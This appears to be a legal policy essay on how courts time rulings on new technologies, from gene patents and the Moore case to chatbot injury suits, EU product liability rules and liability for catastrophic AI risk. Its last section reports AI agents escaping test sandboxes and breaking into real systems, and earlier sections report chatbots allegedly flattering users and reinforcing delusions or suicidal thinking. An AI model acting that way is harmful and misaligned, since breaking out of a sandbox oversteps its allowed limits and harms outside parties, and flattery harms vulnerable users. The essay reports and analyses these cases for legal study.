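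In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc.* (2013), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable. Complementary DNA, which scientists make in a laboratory by leaving out the parts of a gene that do not code for a protein, can be patentable because it does not occur naturally. Thomas drew this line from *Chakrabarty*, so the early ruling helped the Court decide the later case. He did not defer to the Patent Office's practice, partly because the government itself now argued that isolated DNA was not patentable. He wrote that companies that had relied on the practice should take their concerns to Congress.

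The Court faced fairly little pressure to protect companies that had relied on gene patents. A patent normally expires twenty years after the application, so the oldest gene patents had already lapsed, and Myriad's 1995 application would have protected it for only about two more years. For patents already granted, waiting made a change in the law less disruptive. Companies also kept their claims to complementary DNA, which mattered more for making drugs than for testing patients.

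Much of the harm from the wait fell on patients. Myriad charged more than $3,000 for its full test, and on the day of the ruling a competitor announced one for $995. Myriad sued several competitors under related patent claims that the Supreme Court had not considered, and lost on appeal in December 2014. The ruling came too late for women who had been unable to afford the test or to get a second opinion from another laboratory. It also did not require Myriad to share its private database of mutations, which helped the company interpret results that puzzled its competitors.

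European legislators settled the question much earlier and reached the opposite answer. A 1998 EU directive allows patents on isolated genes, and these patents remain available in Britain and the EU, according to *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research*.

### What gene patents did to research

The justices worried that gene patents would tie up the basic material of research. Sampat and Williams point out that there was no good empirical evidence for or against this when the Court ruled. Thousands of patents had been granted over thirty years of waiting, but nobody had made the comparison the justices needed to test their concern.

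The closest evidence, from *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013), concerned a different kind of right. Celera, a private company, was racing the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it restricted access to the data by contract until the public project sequenced the same gene, which happened in every case by 2003. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions were associated with declines of around 30 percent in later research and product development. The restrictions lasted at most about two years for any gene, but the declines persisted afterward.

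Sampat and Williams then studied patents directly. Companies sought patents on the genes that looked most promising, so a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would mislead. By 2012, laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 13.6 percent of patented genes and 6.2 percent of the rest, but the patented genes had attracted more research even before the patents.

To get around this, they looked only at the 15,524 genes that appeared in applications filed between late 2000 and 2005. Applicants won patents on 4,858 of these genes and none on the other 10,666. The two groups had attracted similar amounts of research and similar numbers of drug trials before the applications, so the second group was a reasonable guide to what would have happened to the first without patents. Sampat and Williams found almost no difference between the groups afterwards. For both publications and drug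 trials, their 95 percent confidence intervals ruled out changes of more than about 2 percent in either direction.

Sampat and Williams checked the result using differences in how lenient patent examiners are. If the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, getting a lenient examiner raises a gene's chance of being patented but is unrelated to how promising the gene is. This method was less precise but led to the same conclusion, which also appears in the published version (Sampat and Williams 2019).

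The most plausible reason the two findings differ is disclosure. Anyone could read the gene sequences in the patent applications, including those that failed, whereas Celera limited who could use its data and how. Scientists could therefore begin work on a patented gene and negotiate a licence later. If this explanation is right, *Myriad* might have the unwelcome side effect of leading companies to keep discoveries secret when they cannot patent them, and Celera's history suggests that secrecy can harm research more than patents do.

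The evidence on diagnostic tests, the *Myriad* plaintiffs' concern, is less reassuring. Patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to have a test, against an average of 12 percent, and the data cannot rule out a relative decline of up to 17 percent. The study also measured only whether any test existed. BRCA1 counted as having a test because Myriad sold one, so the study could not detect the high price or the lack of a second opinion.

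Neither study measures the harm from leaving the law unsettled. Uncertainty about whether genes were patentable could have discouraged work on both groups of genes that Sampat and Williams compared, and their method would not detect that. Their results still suggest that the Court's delay harmed research less than many critics of gene patents feared, but they provide much less evidence about the harm to patients.

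### Property in removed cells

State courts faced a related question about the people whose cells researchers use. John Moore had his spleen removed at the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles in 1976 as part of his leukemia treatment. According to his complaint, his doctor, David Golde, had already arranged to study the spleen but did not tell him. For seven years Moore traveled from Seattle to give more samples, believing his health required it. Golde developed a cell line from Moore's blood cells, the university patented it, and a biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

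In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California considered only whether the conduct Moore alleged would have broken the law. It held that Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose his interests, because a doctor who stands to gain from a procedure may recommend it for the wrong reasons, and a reasonable patient would want to know. But it rejected Moore's claim for conversion, the wrongful use of someone else's property, by 5–2.

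Justice Edward Panelli, writing for the majority, was concerned that researchers who had done nothing wrong would be held liable. Conversion does not require fault, so a scientist who received cells from a colleague could be liable without knowing that the patient had never agreed. Laboratories routinely shared cell lines, usually for free, and about half of the researchers in a survey of medical institutions used human tissue. Panelli thought that the duty of disclosure protected patients well enough, and that the legislature should decide whether to go further.

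He also quoted a congressional study which concluded that ending the uncertainty might matter more to biotechnology than how a court or legislature ended it. This is a strong argument for ruling early on questions of ownership, because companies can bargain under almost any clear rule. But it does not help courts choose a rule, and a clear rule against patients leaves them little to bargain with.

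Justice Allen Broussard objected that the majority gave too little weight to the facts of the case, whereas Schauer warns that judges give the facts in front of them too much. Golde allegedly knew that the cells were valuable before he took them and hid this from Moore. The court could have allowed the conversion claim against defendants who knew about the deception, and left claims against innocent scientists who later obtained the cells for another case.

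Panelli declined to say that removed cells could never be property. But refusing to extend conversion favored the researchers. Unless the legislature acted, they could keep the profits and patients would have to rely on disclosure. The patent also helped the researchers, because Panelli cited *Chakrabarty* in reasoning that the cell line was a human invention and so could not belong to Moore. A 1980 ruling about what inventors may patent thus helped settle a dispute about what patients own, an issue nobody had argued in the earlier case.

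### One field trial

Within a few years of *Chakrabarty*, the courts again faced the fears that Burger had declined to weigh in that case. Two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley wanted to spray crops with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage. It would have been the first deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together by scientists. NIH had banned such releases in 1976, but in 1978 it allowed its director to make exceptions.

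NIH's advisory committee first backed the experiment 7–5, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19–0 in favor, and NIH's director approved the experiment in June 1983. Environmental groups sued that September. On 18 May 1984, a week before the experiment was due to start, a federal judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other release.

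In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit upheld the first part of the order and lifted the second. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. NIH had warned in the 1970s that a dangerous organism might spread, and that stopping the experiments later would not stop it. Yet the committee's only recorded discussion of whether these bacteria would spread was one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. It said that few live cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but it did not address what the surviving cells might do.

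The wider ban rested on the trial judge's view that NIH probably had to study its whole program of releases first. Wright thought that such a study would be helpful, but that the law might not require one if NIH examined each experiment properly. He therefore let NIH consider other releases, but warned that courts could stop those too if NIH reviewed them just as carelessly.

Wright could give early and narrow relief because the statute required him to decide only whether NIH had seriously examined the possible danger from the bacteria, which he could do from the agency's records. He did not have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. He also had only one planned release to postpone. Nobody yet depended on the bacteria, and the scientists could go ahead once NIH had done its work, but no court could recall the bacteria after their release. An order stopping a product that millions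 of people already used would have been much harder to keep narrow.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but worried about delay. The environmental groups had not objected while NIH was considering the experiment, and he feared that opponents of science would use such suits to cripple a promising field. The altered bacteria did not reach an open field until April 1987, almost three years late, though local opposition and reviews by other agencies also contributed to the delay. Later judges did not treat *Heckler* as a reason to stop every test. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records that a court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit to test altered bacteria. In 1989, another court ruled that NIH did not have to update its environmental study for revised research guidelines, because new developments had not increased the risks beyond those it had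 already considered, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989).

The relief also depended on a federal decision that a court could review. The university needed NIH's approval because it took NIH money for this kind of research, and the court could stop the university because that approval was defective. Private companies did not need approval. When the same campaigners tried to bar NIH from approving private proposals, the trial court noted that the agency asked companies only for "voluntary compliance", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Even when a project needs federal approval, a challenger would find it harder to win a case like *Heckler* today, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to give agencies substantial deference about how extensive their environmental studies must be.

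## Injury claims against AI developers

In *Heckler*, a court could stop a field trial before anyone released the bacteria, but people who sue AI developers for injuries do so after the harm has happened, over products that millions already use. Their suits have so far produced one influential ruling, a group of settlements and very little binding precedent.

### How *Garcia* ended

Judge Conway's order of May 2025 went beyond the product question. It let Megan Garcia pursue most of her claims, including two against Google, which allegedly supplied technology for the app and knew of its dangers. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the conduct Garcia described had affected her son and not her directly.

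Character Technologies' main defense was free speech. Courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and the company's lawyer argued that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of its customers. But she thought the company had listed similarities between its chatbots and video games without explaining them. Video games have constitutional protection because they communicate ideas through plot, characters and dialogue, and she wanted to know how a language model's words do the same. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave decisions to a language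 model.

Conway was therefore "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, but the company could have made the argument again with evidence. Instead, it asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the request, arguing that Conway had overlooked the expressive decisions developers make when they train and fine-tune a model. She refused permission on 15 July 2025, according to National Law Review. According to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026), the parties announced a settlement with largely undisclosed terms on 7 January 2026. Related suits in Texas, Colorado and New York were also heading for settlement.

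Lawyers now cite the order often, although it relies on little legal authority. Apart from the Lyft decision, Conway relied on a recommendation about the dating app Grindr that no judge adopted, because the parties also ended that case early.

### The suits against OpenAI

The largest group of cases is California's coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The state's Judicial Council placed it in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, where Judge Ethan Schulman oversees it. On 4 August 2026 he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits on 16 October and expects them to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who died, and the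 others concern two people who say months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic. Schulman does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product.

These suits have much in common. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers stressed that the first eight involved the same version of the same product, and that they expected the same defences in each. The plaintiffs object to features of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, such as its stored memories of users, its humanlike manner and its habit of agreeing with people. A court would learn little from a twelfth suit about those features that it could not learn from the first few. The order also assigned any appeals to a single district of California's Court of Appeal. A published opinion from any district binds every trial court in the state unless another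 district disagrees, so three judges could settle the product question for California.

State and federal courts are both handling suits over the same two deaths. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. Her estate's suit is part of the California proceeding. His estate sued in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state case was so similar, but he refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a design might encourage self-harm without encouraging violence against others, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful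 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that federal judges may step aside for a state case only in exceptional circumstances.

Seeborg decided only that his court would keep the case, though the estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, describes the ruling as the denial of a motion to dismiss. The suit has since gone to Judge William Orrick, and in late November the firm's summary of the case listed no further ruling. If both suits continue, a federal judge and a state judge will each decide claims about the same model. Their decisions would be only partly independent, since much of the evidence would be the same.

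Florida is the other main setting for these claims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. By Rinkerman's account, she alleges that any thinking person would have concluded from the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT that he was planning violence, and she alleges that OpenAI had not designed the system to alert a human. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not seem to have ruled.

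Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Rinkerman lists ten counts: four under the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices, two each for negligence and strict liability, and one each for fraud and public nuisance. Uthmeier wants damages and an order that would, among other things, require a parent's consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. A state can afford to litigate longer than a bereaved family, so this suit may be more likely than a family's to reach an appeals court. That is far from certain, though, because states also settle, as 47 had just done with Meta by the end of August.

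### Eight questions in one claim

A typical complaint combines questions that a judge can answer by reading it with others that need documents, experts and a jury.

| Question | Can a judge answer it from the complaint? | What further cases would add | Who could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Usually | Little on the definition, more on unfamiliar uses such as medical advice | The state's high court or legislature |
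| Did the developer owe its users a duty of care? | Usually | Evidence of which harms were foreseeable | The state's high court or legislature |
| Did it owe other people a duty? | Only in clear cases | What staff knew, and how often warnings would be false alarms | The state's high court or legislature |
| Does Section 230 bar the claim? | Usually | Harder mixtures of generated and quoted text | Congress or the US Supreme Court |
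| Does the First Amendment bar it? | Sometimes | How developers shape what a model writes | The US Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| Was the design defective? | Rarely | Test results and internal warnings | The trial judge or an appeals court, for that case |
| Was a safer design feasible? | Rarely | Comparisons between models | The same |
| Did the design cause the harm? | Rarely | Better evidence about risk in general, little about any one person | The same |

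### Products, words and duties

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Character Technologies argued its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. Two judges had already disagreed on this issue in social media cases, and neither needed a trial to decide it. In 2023 a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that particular features of such platforms were similar enough to physical products.

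Whether an AI system counts as a product matters less than the attention it gets might suggest, because a negligence claim can go ahead either way. Conway's ruling on negligence did not depend on her ruling on products. If a court wrongly decided the product question for developers early on, plaintiffs would lose strict liability but could still pursue their other theories.

Newer suits test the line Conway drew between an app's design and the words within it. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Both complaints concern the advice ChatGPT gave,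 and a missing age check would not explain either injury.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows how a court might reason. Two people nearly died after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. A court could plausibly treat a medication schedule that a model calculates for one patient either as ideas or as a product. A higher court could learn something from more cases of this sort that it would not learn from more companion chatbot cases.

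Whether a developer owes its users a duty of care is also mainly a legal question. Florida courts generally impose no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant had custody of the person, and Conway found no authority for extending that exception to a chatbot. She relied on a broader rule, from a 1992 case against a power company, that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia satisfied that rule by alleging that the defendants knew the risks.

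Whether developers owe a duty to strangers is a harder question. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The legislature later limited this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, which shows that lawmakers sometimes narrow a common law duty they think is too broad. A chatbot's developer has no such professional relationship with its users, and usually no human reads their conversations.

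False alarms are another reason for caution. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose, with invented rates, that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a filter detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It would find 630 attackers and flag about 70,000 harmless people, or about 111 for every attacker it found. Whether a general duty to report users to the police would be sensible depends heavily on the real rates, which a court cannot learn from a complaint.

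A narrower duty can avoid that problem. In a suit from April 2026, a woman alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her former boyfriend's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. According to the complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a human reviewer restored the account the next day, although it held chat logs naming people he was stalking, including her. If she can prove this, a court could decide whether a company must act once an employee has seen a threat to a named person, and leave for another case whether it must monitor everyone else. A San Francisco judge has already granted her a limited order requiring OpenAI to keep the account locked for about three weeks and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Like the judges in *Heckler*, he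 could act quickly because a short delay would do little harm.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 was the main obstacle to suits against social media companies, but it has been much less important in suits over injuries linked to chatbots. By October 2025 no defendant in those suits had relied on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). The statute does not protect a service from liability for information it provides itself, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider. A chatbot composes a new reply to each user, so its developer is probably at least partly responsible for creating that reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez*, observing that a program that writes poetry does more than select or arrange other people's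 material.

The defendants' best argument for Section 230 protection is that a model learns from other people's text and replies to a user's own prompt. This is fairly convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but weak when the chatbot writes to a frightened teenager in the voice of a fictional character. A court could therefore rule early that Section 230 does not cover text a model composes, and leave quotations and summaries for later. A developer that raised the defence and lost would normally have to wait for a final judgment before appealing, as the Ninth Circuit held in the social media case.

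### Is the output speech?

The First Amendment question has the largest consequences. Calvert (2026) thinks the Constitution protects chatbot output. If it does, he writes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. That test requires speech directed at producing imminent lawless action, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a developer intended that.

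His prediction may be too sweeping. People recover damages for several kinds of speech, including libel and fraud. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money, and OpenAI won largely because it had taken reasonable care. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, notes that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A court could also hold that a chatbot's output is speech and still allow a claim that the company never checked its users' ages, because that claim doesn't depend on any idea the chatbot expressed.

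The two sides also disagree about whether a model's output is human expression. FIRE regards the output as carrying its developer's expression, since people choose how to train the model. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, told Bloomberg Government that the output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and does not communicate any person's thoughts. Each side is partly right, because developers deliberately train models to have a certain tone and refuse certain requests, but no one at the company chooses the particular sentence a user reads.

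Each side's position makes another part of its case harder to argue. A company that says the output expresses its own choices nearly concedes that Section 230 does not apply, and will find it harder to argue that it could not foresee or control what the chatbot wrote. A plaintiff who says the words express no human being's choices must still persuade a jury that the company's design decisions produced them.

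### Defects, safer designs and causes

States use different tests for whether a design is defective, so even a full trial on GPT-4o in one state would not settle the question in another. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, but in 2015 Florida's Supreme Court declined to require one.

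A safer chatbot might end a conversation about suicide, keep no record of a user's delusions between sessions, or agree with the user less readily. Usually only the developer has run the tests needed to judge whether any of these changes would have been feasible and what drawbacks they would have had for other users. Ending every conversation that mentions suicide, for example, could cut off people who are asking for help.

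Later products offer useful comparisons, but courts differ on when plaintiffs can use them as evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adults name someone the company may contact if they seem to be at serious risk. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective, though they may allow the evidence if the company disputes that the improvement was feasible. California's courts allow it more freely in strict liability cases. The judges in the two Soelberg suits might therefore let juries see different evidence about the same model, and the suits could have different results for that reason alone.

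Causation is usually the question that depends most on the facts of each case. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI answers that he already had serious problems and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted, as Calvert reports. A ruling in another family's case could not resolve this dispute.

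Further suits could help answer the more general question of whether long conversations with a chatbot raise the risk of suicide at all, because they can provide access to the developer's records. Lawsuits bring in only people who were harmed, and researchers need to compare them with similar people who used the product differently or not at all. The records would make that comparison possible. The number of suits can't answer the question, because some users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases put ChatGPT's American users at 67.7 million a week. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if users resemble everyone else, around 9,500 of them would die that way in a year without any effect from ChatGPT, some of them shortly after using it. With that comparison, judges could assess the experts' general evidence once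 for many cases and leave each family's circumstances to separate test trials.

*Walters* shows how much evidence can matter even in a simple case. The Georgia judge refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). In May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, OpenAI won without a trial. According to Bar & Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the court cited the company's work to reduce false output and its repeated warnings to users, and noted that Walters had admitted under oath that he suffered no actual damages. The judge could not have known any of this from the complaint. But OpenAI had to defend itself for another sixteen months against a claim that failed.

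### When to decide the speech defence

Developers want courts to decide their free-speech defence before the exchange of evidence, the most expensive part of a suit. A company benefits less from a right to speak if it must spend years and millions of dollars proving it, and a small developer may settle or make its model refuse lawful conversations instead. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar, told Bloomberg Government that no jury should decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide too favourably. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology fears that if courts deny protection to chatbot output, a government could dictate which political views chatbots express, a danger that extends well beyond injury suits.

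Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that preliminary wins such as Garcia's encourage more lawyers to sue and may give families false hope. The number of suits grew after the ruling in Garcia's case, but so did the number of people using chatbots, which may explain some of the increase.

Plaintiffs respond that the defence depends on facts about how models work, and that a judge can't tell from a complaint how far a developer shaped a particular reply. They argue that a company that wants constitutional protection for its design choices should have to show what those choices were. They can also point out that a mistaken ruling for the developers would be close to permanent, while a mistaken refusal to dismiss would prolong a case the company could still win.

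The plaintiffs have the better argument on whether chatbot output is speech in general, but not on every claim. The conversations are usually available from the start, because the user or his family has them. If a claim rests only on the ideas in a story the user asked for, more evidence about training is unlikely to save it, and a judge could dismiss it early. If it rests on a missing age check, she can let it proceed just as early. In both cases she could assume, without deciding, that the output is speech, as the Supreme Court did with privacy in *Quon*. Conway could have done this for much of Garcia's suit. Claims about a chatbot's manner, such as constant flattery, are difficult because the design can harm a user only through the words. A judge would need the evidence about training to decide those claims.

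Developers sued in California's state courts may also have a faster route under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which aims to stop people from using lawsuits to silence speech. The law lets a defendant file an early motion to strike a claim that arises from protected speech. The plaintiff must then produce some evidence that she could win, and the exchange of evidence normally stops until the judge rules. A defendant who loses the motion can appeal immediately. Whether an injury claim about a chatbot's design arises from protected speech is disputed, so such an appeal could produce the first binding decision on chatbot output, made by judges with little evidence before them.

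### Europe's answer by statute

A legislature can settle some of these questions for everyone before injuries occur. In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, but Congress has not passed it. The European Union has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date.

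The directive defines software as a product, even when it runs on the maker's own servers, so courts need not decide whether a chatbot is enough like a physical good to count as one. The maker is strictly liable if a defect in the software causes death, physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

Courts must still decide whether a product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, considering its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. But the directive makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal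 link that the claimant shows is likely, unless the company rebuts the presumption. European lawmakers therefore answered the legal question themselves and moved much of the risk of factual uncertainty from the injured person to the company.

The directive does not settle whether harmful words can make a product defective. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company sued over a chatbot's medical advice will surely cite that case. The claimant will answer that a program generated the advice, and that the program is a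 product.

The new directive was also slow. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more than four years will have passed before it applies to any product. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one, so courts will have to decide whether an updated model qualifies. The Commission also proposed a companion law to help people who sue over AI under ordinary fault rules, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. If the new directive proves mistaken, the Commission will have to propose a correction, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments will have to agree to it. Lawyers argued for decades over whether the 1985 directive covered software before legislators changed the text.

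## Disputes over AI agents, dangerous capabilities and safety rules

Injury suits over chatbots are numerous, so a higher court that waits will have several to compare. Some other dangers from frontier AI may never produce a series of cases. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or an agent might break into the computers that run a power grid. Such an event might happen only once, and no judge could reverse it. The damage might also exceed what the developer and its insurers could pay.

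### When the cases come too late

Suppose AI systems cause a certain kind of major accident once every five years on average (an invented rate). A higher court that wanted to see three lower-court rulings would wait about fifteen years for the third accident, then another three and a half years for a suit over that accident to go through trial and appeal at median speed. In Clark and Kastellec's model, k, the loss from each further wait, would include the accident itself, because nobody could sue for damages until it had happened. With a k that large, a court should rule at its first opportunity.

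A legal question can be common even if the accident that makes it important is rare. For example, a dispute about online shopping can raise the question of whether a company is responsible for what its AI agent does. Judges can learn something about the law from that dispute, but not much about the danger. They also risk, as Schauer describes, writing a rule for a harmless case that later courts apply to a dangerous one.

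The usual objection to ruling before any harm occurs is that the court would have to rely on poor evidence, namely forecasts drawn mostly from the developer's own tests and from experts who disagree. The plaintiff might also lack standing in federal court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to support standing, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) it held that a mere risk of future harm does not ordinarily support a claim for damages. Someone who fears that a model might help a terrorist would probably fail both tests. State courts can be more lenient about standing, but a weak early suit might lose and set a precedent that makes later suits harder to win.

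This objection is convincing when a plaintiff asks a judge to decide how dangerous a technology is, but much weaker when the judge only has to decide whether officials followed a required procedure, as in the suit over frost-resistant bacteria. Few AI releases need an official's approval, however, so challengers can seldom bring that kind of suit.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way for courts to act on catastrophic risk without waiting for a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the threat of damages does little to deter a company from risking a disaster so large that it could never pay for the harm. He would have courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a smaller accident shows that a company ran such a risk. Courts now generally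 reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. He would also make developers strictly liable for "abnormally dangerous" AI activities, just as companies that use explosives are, and have legislatures require insurance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release carries a 10 percent chance of an accident costing $20 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. If the company can pay at most $10 billion, its expected payment for the catastrophe is only $1 million. Because the accident has only a 10 percent chance of happening, a court would have to add $990 million in punitive damages to the $20 million in compensation to make up the missing $99 million.

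That figure depends on the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the jury put the chance at one in 1,000, the punitive damages for the same accident would rise to $9.9 billion. The award also raises a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and $990 million is almost fifty times the $20 million in compensation.

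Other scholars doubt that injury law can do so much alone. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a useful role for it but want regulation as well. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the model of nuclear power and proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic events, capping their liability and requiring them to insure against it. A cap makes insurance easier to obtain, but someone else must bear any loss above it.

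Weil's plan would give courts more cases to learn from, because near misses are more common than disasters. But it works only if a near miss harms someone badly enough that they sue, and the parties do not settle. Delay would also weaken his argument for strict liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a newer version of the summary that Judge Conway consulted, excludes activities in common use from the abnormally dangerous category. Running AI agents is quickly becoming common, although few companies will ever train a frontier model.

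### Intrusions by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, explains that some prompts described the models' surroundings as simulated, but a configuration error had left them a way out. He thinks the models reasonably assumed that the way out was part of the simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), however, found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

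The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. Victims can also sue under it if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Masnick reports a general view that prosecutors are unlikely to charge the AI companies, because no person decided to break in. Courts convicted Robert Morris over a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and did more damage than he intended, but he meant it to enter other people's computers. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended their systems to do that.

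On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit ruled on how the hacking statute applies to agents, in a much less serious dispute. In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, Amazon had sued over a browser assistant that shops on its site for customers. In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop because Amazon had withdrawn its permission, even if its customers had given theirs. The appeals court threw out that order. It wrote of the agent, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", and held that the statute refers to access by a person, who in this case was the customer.

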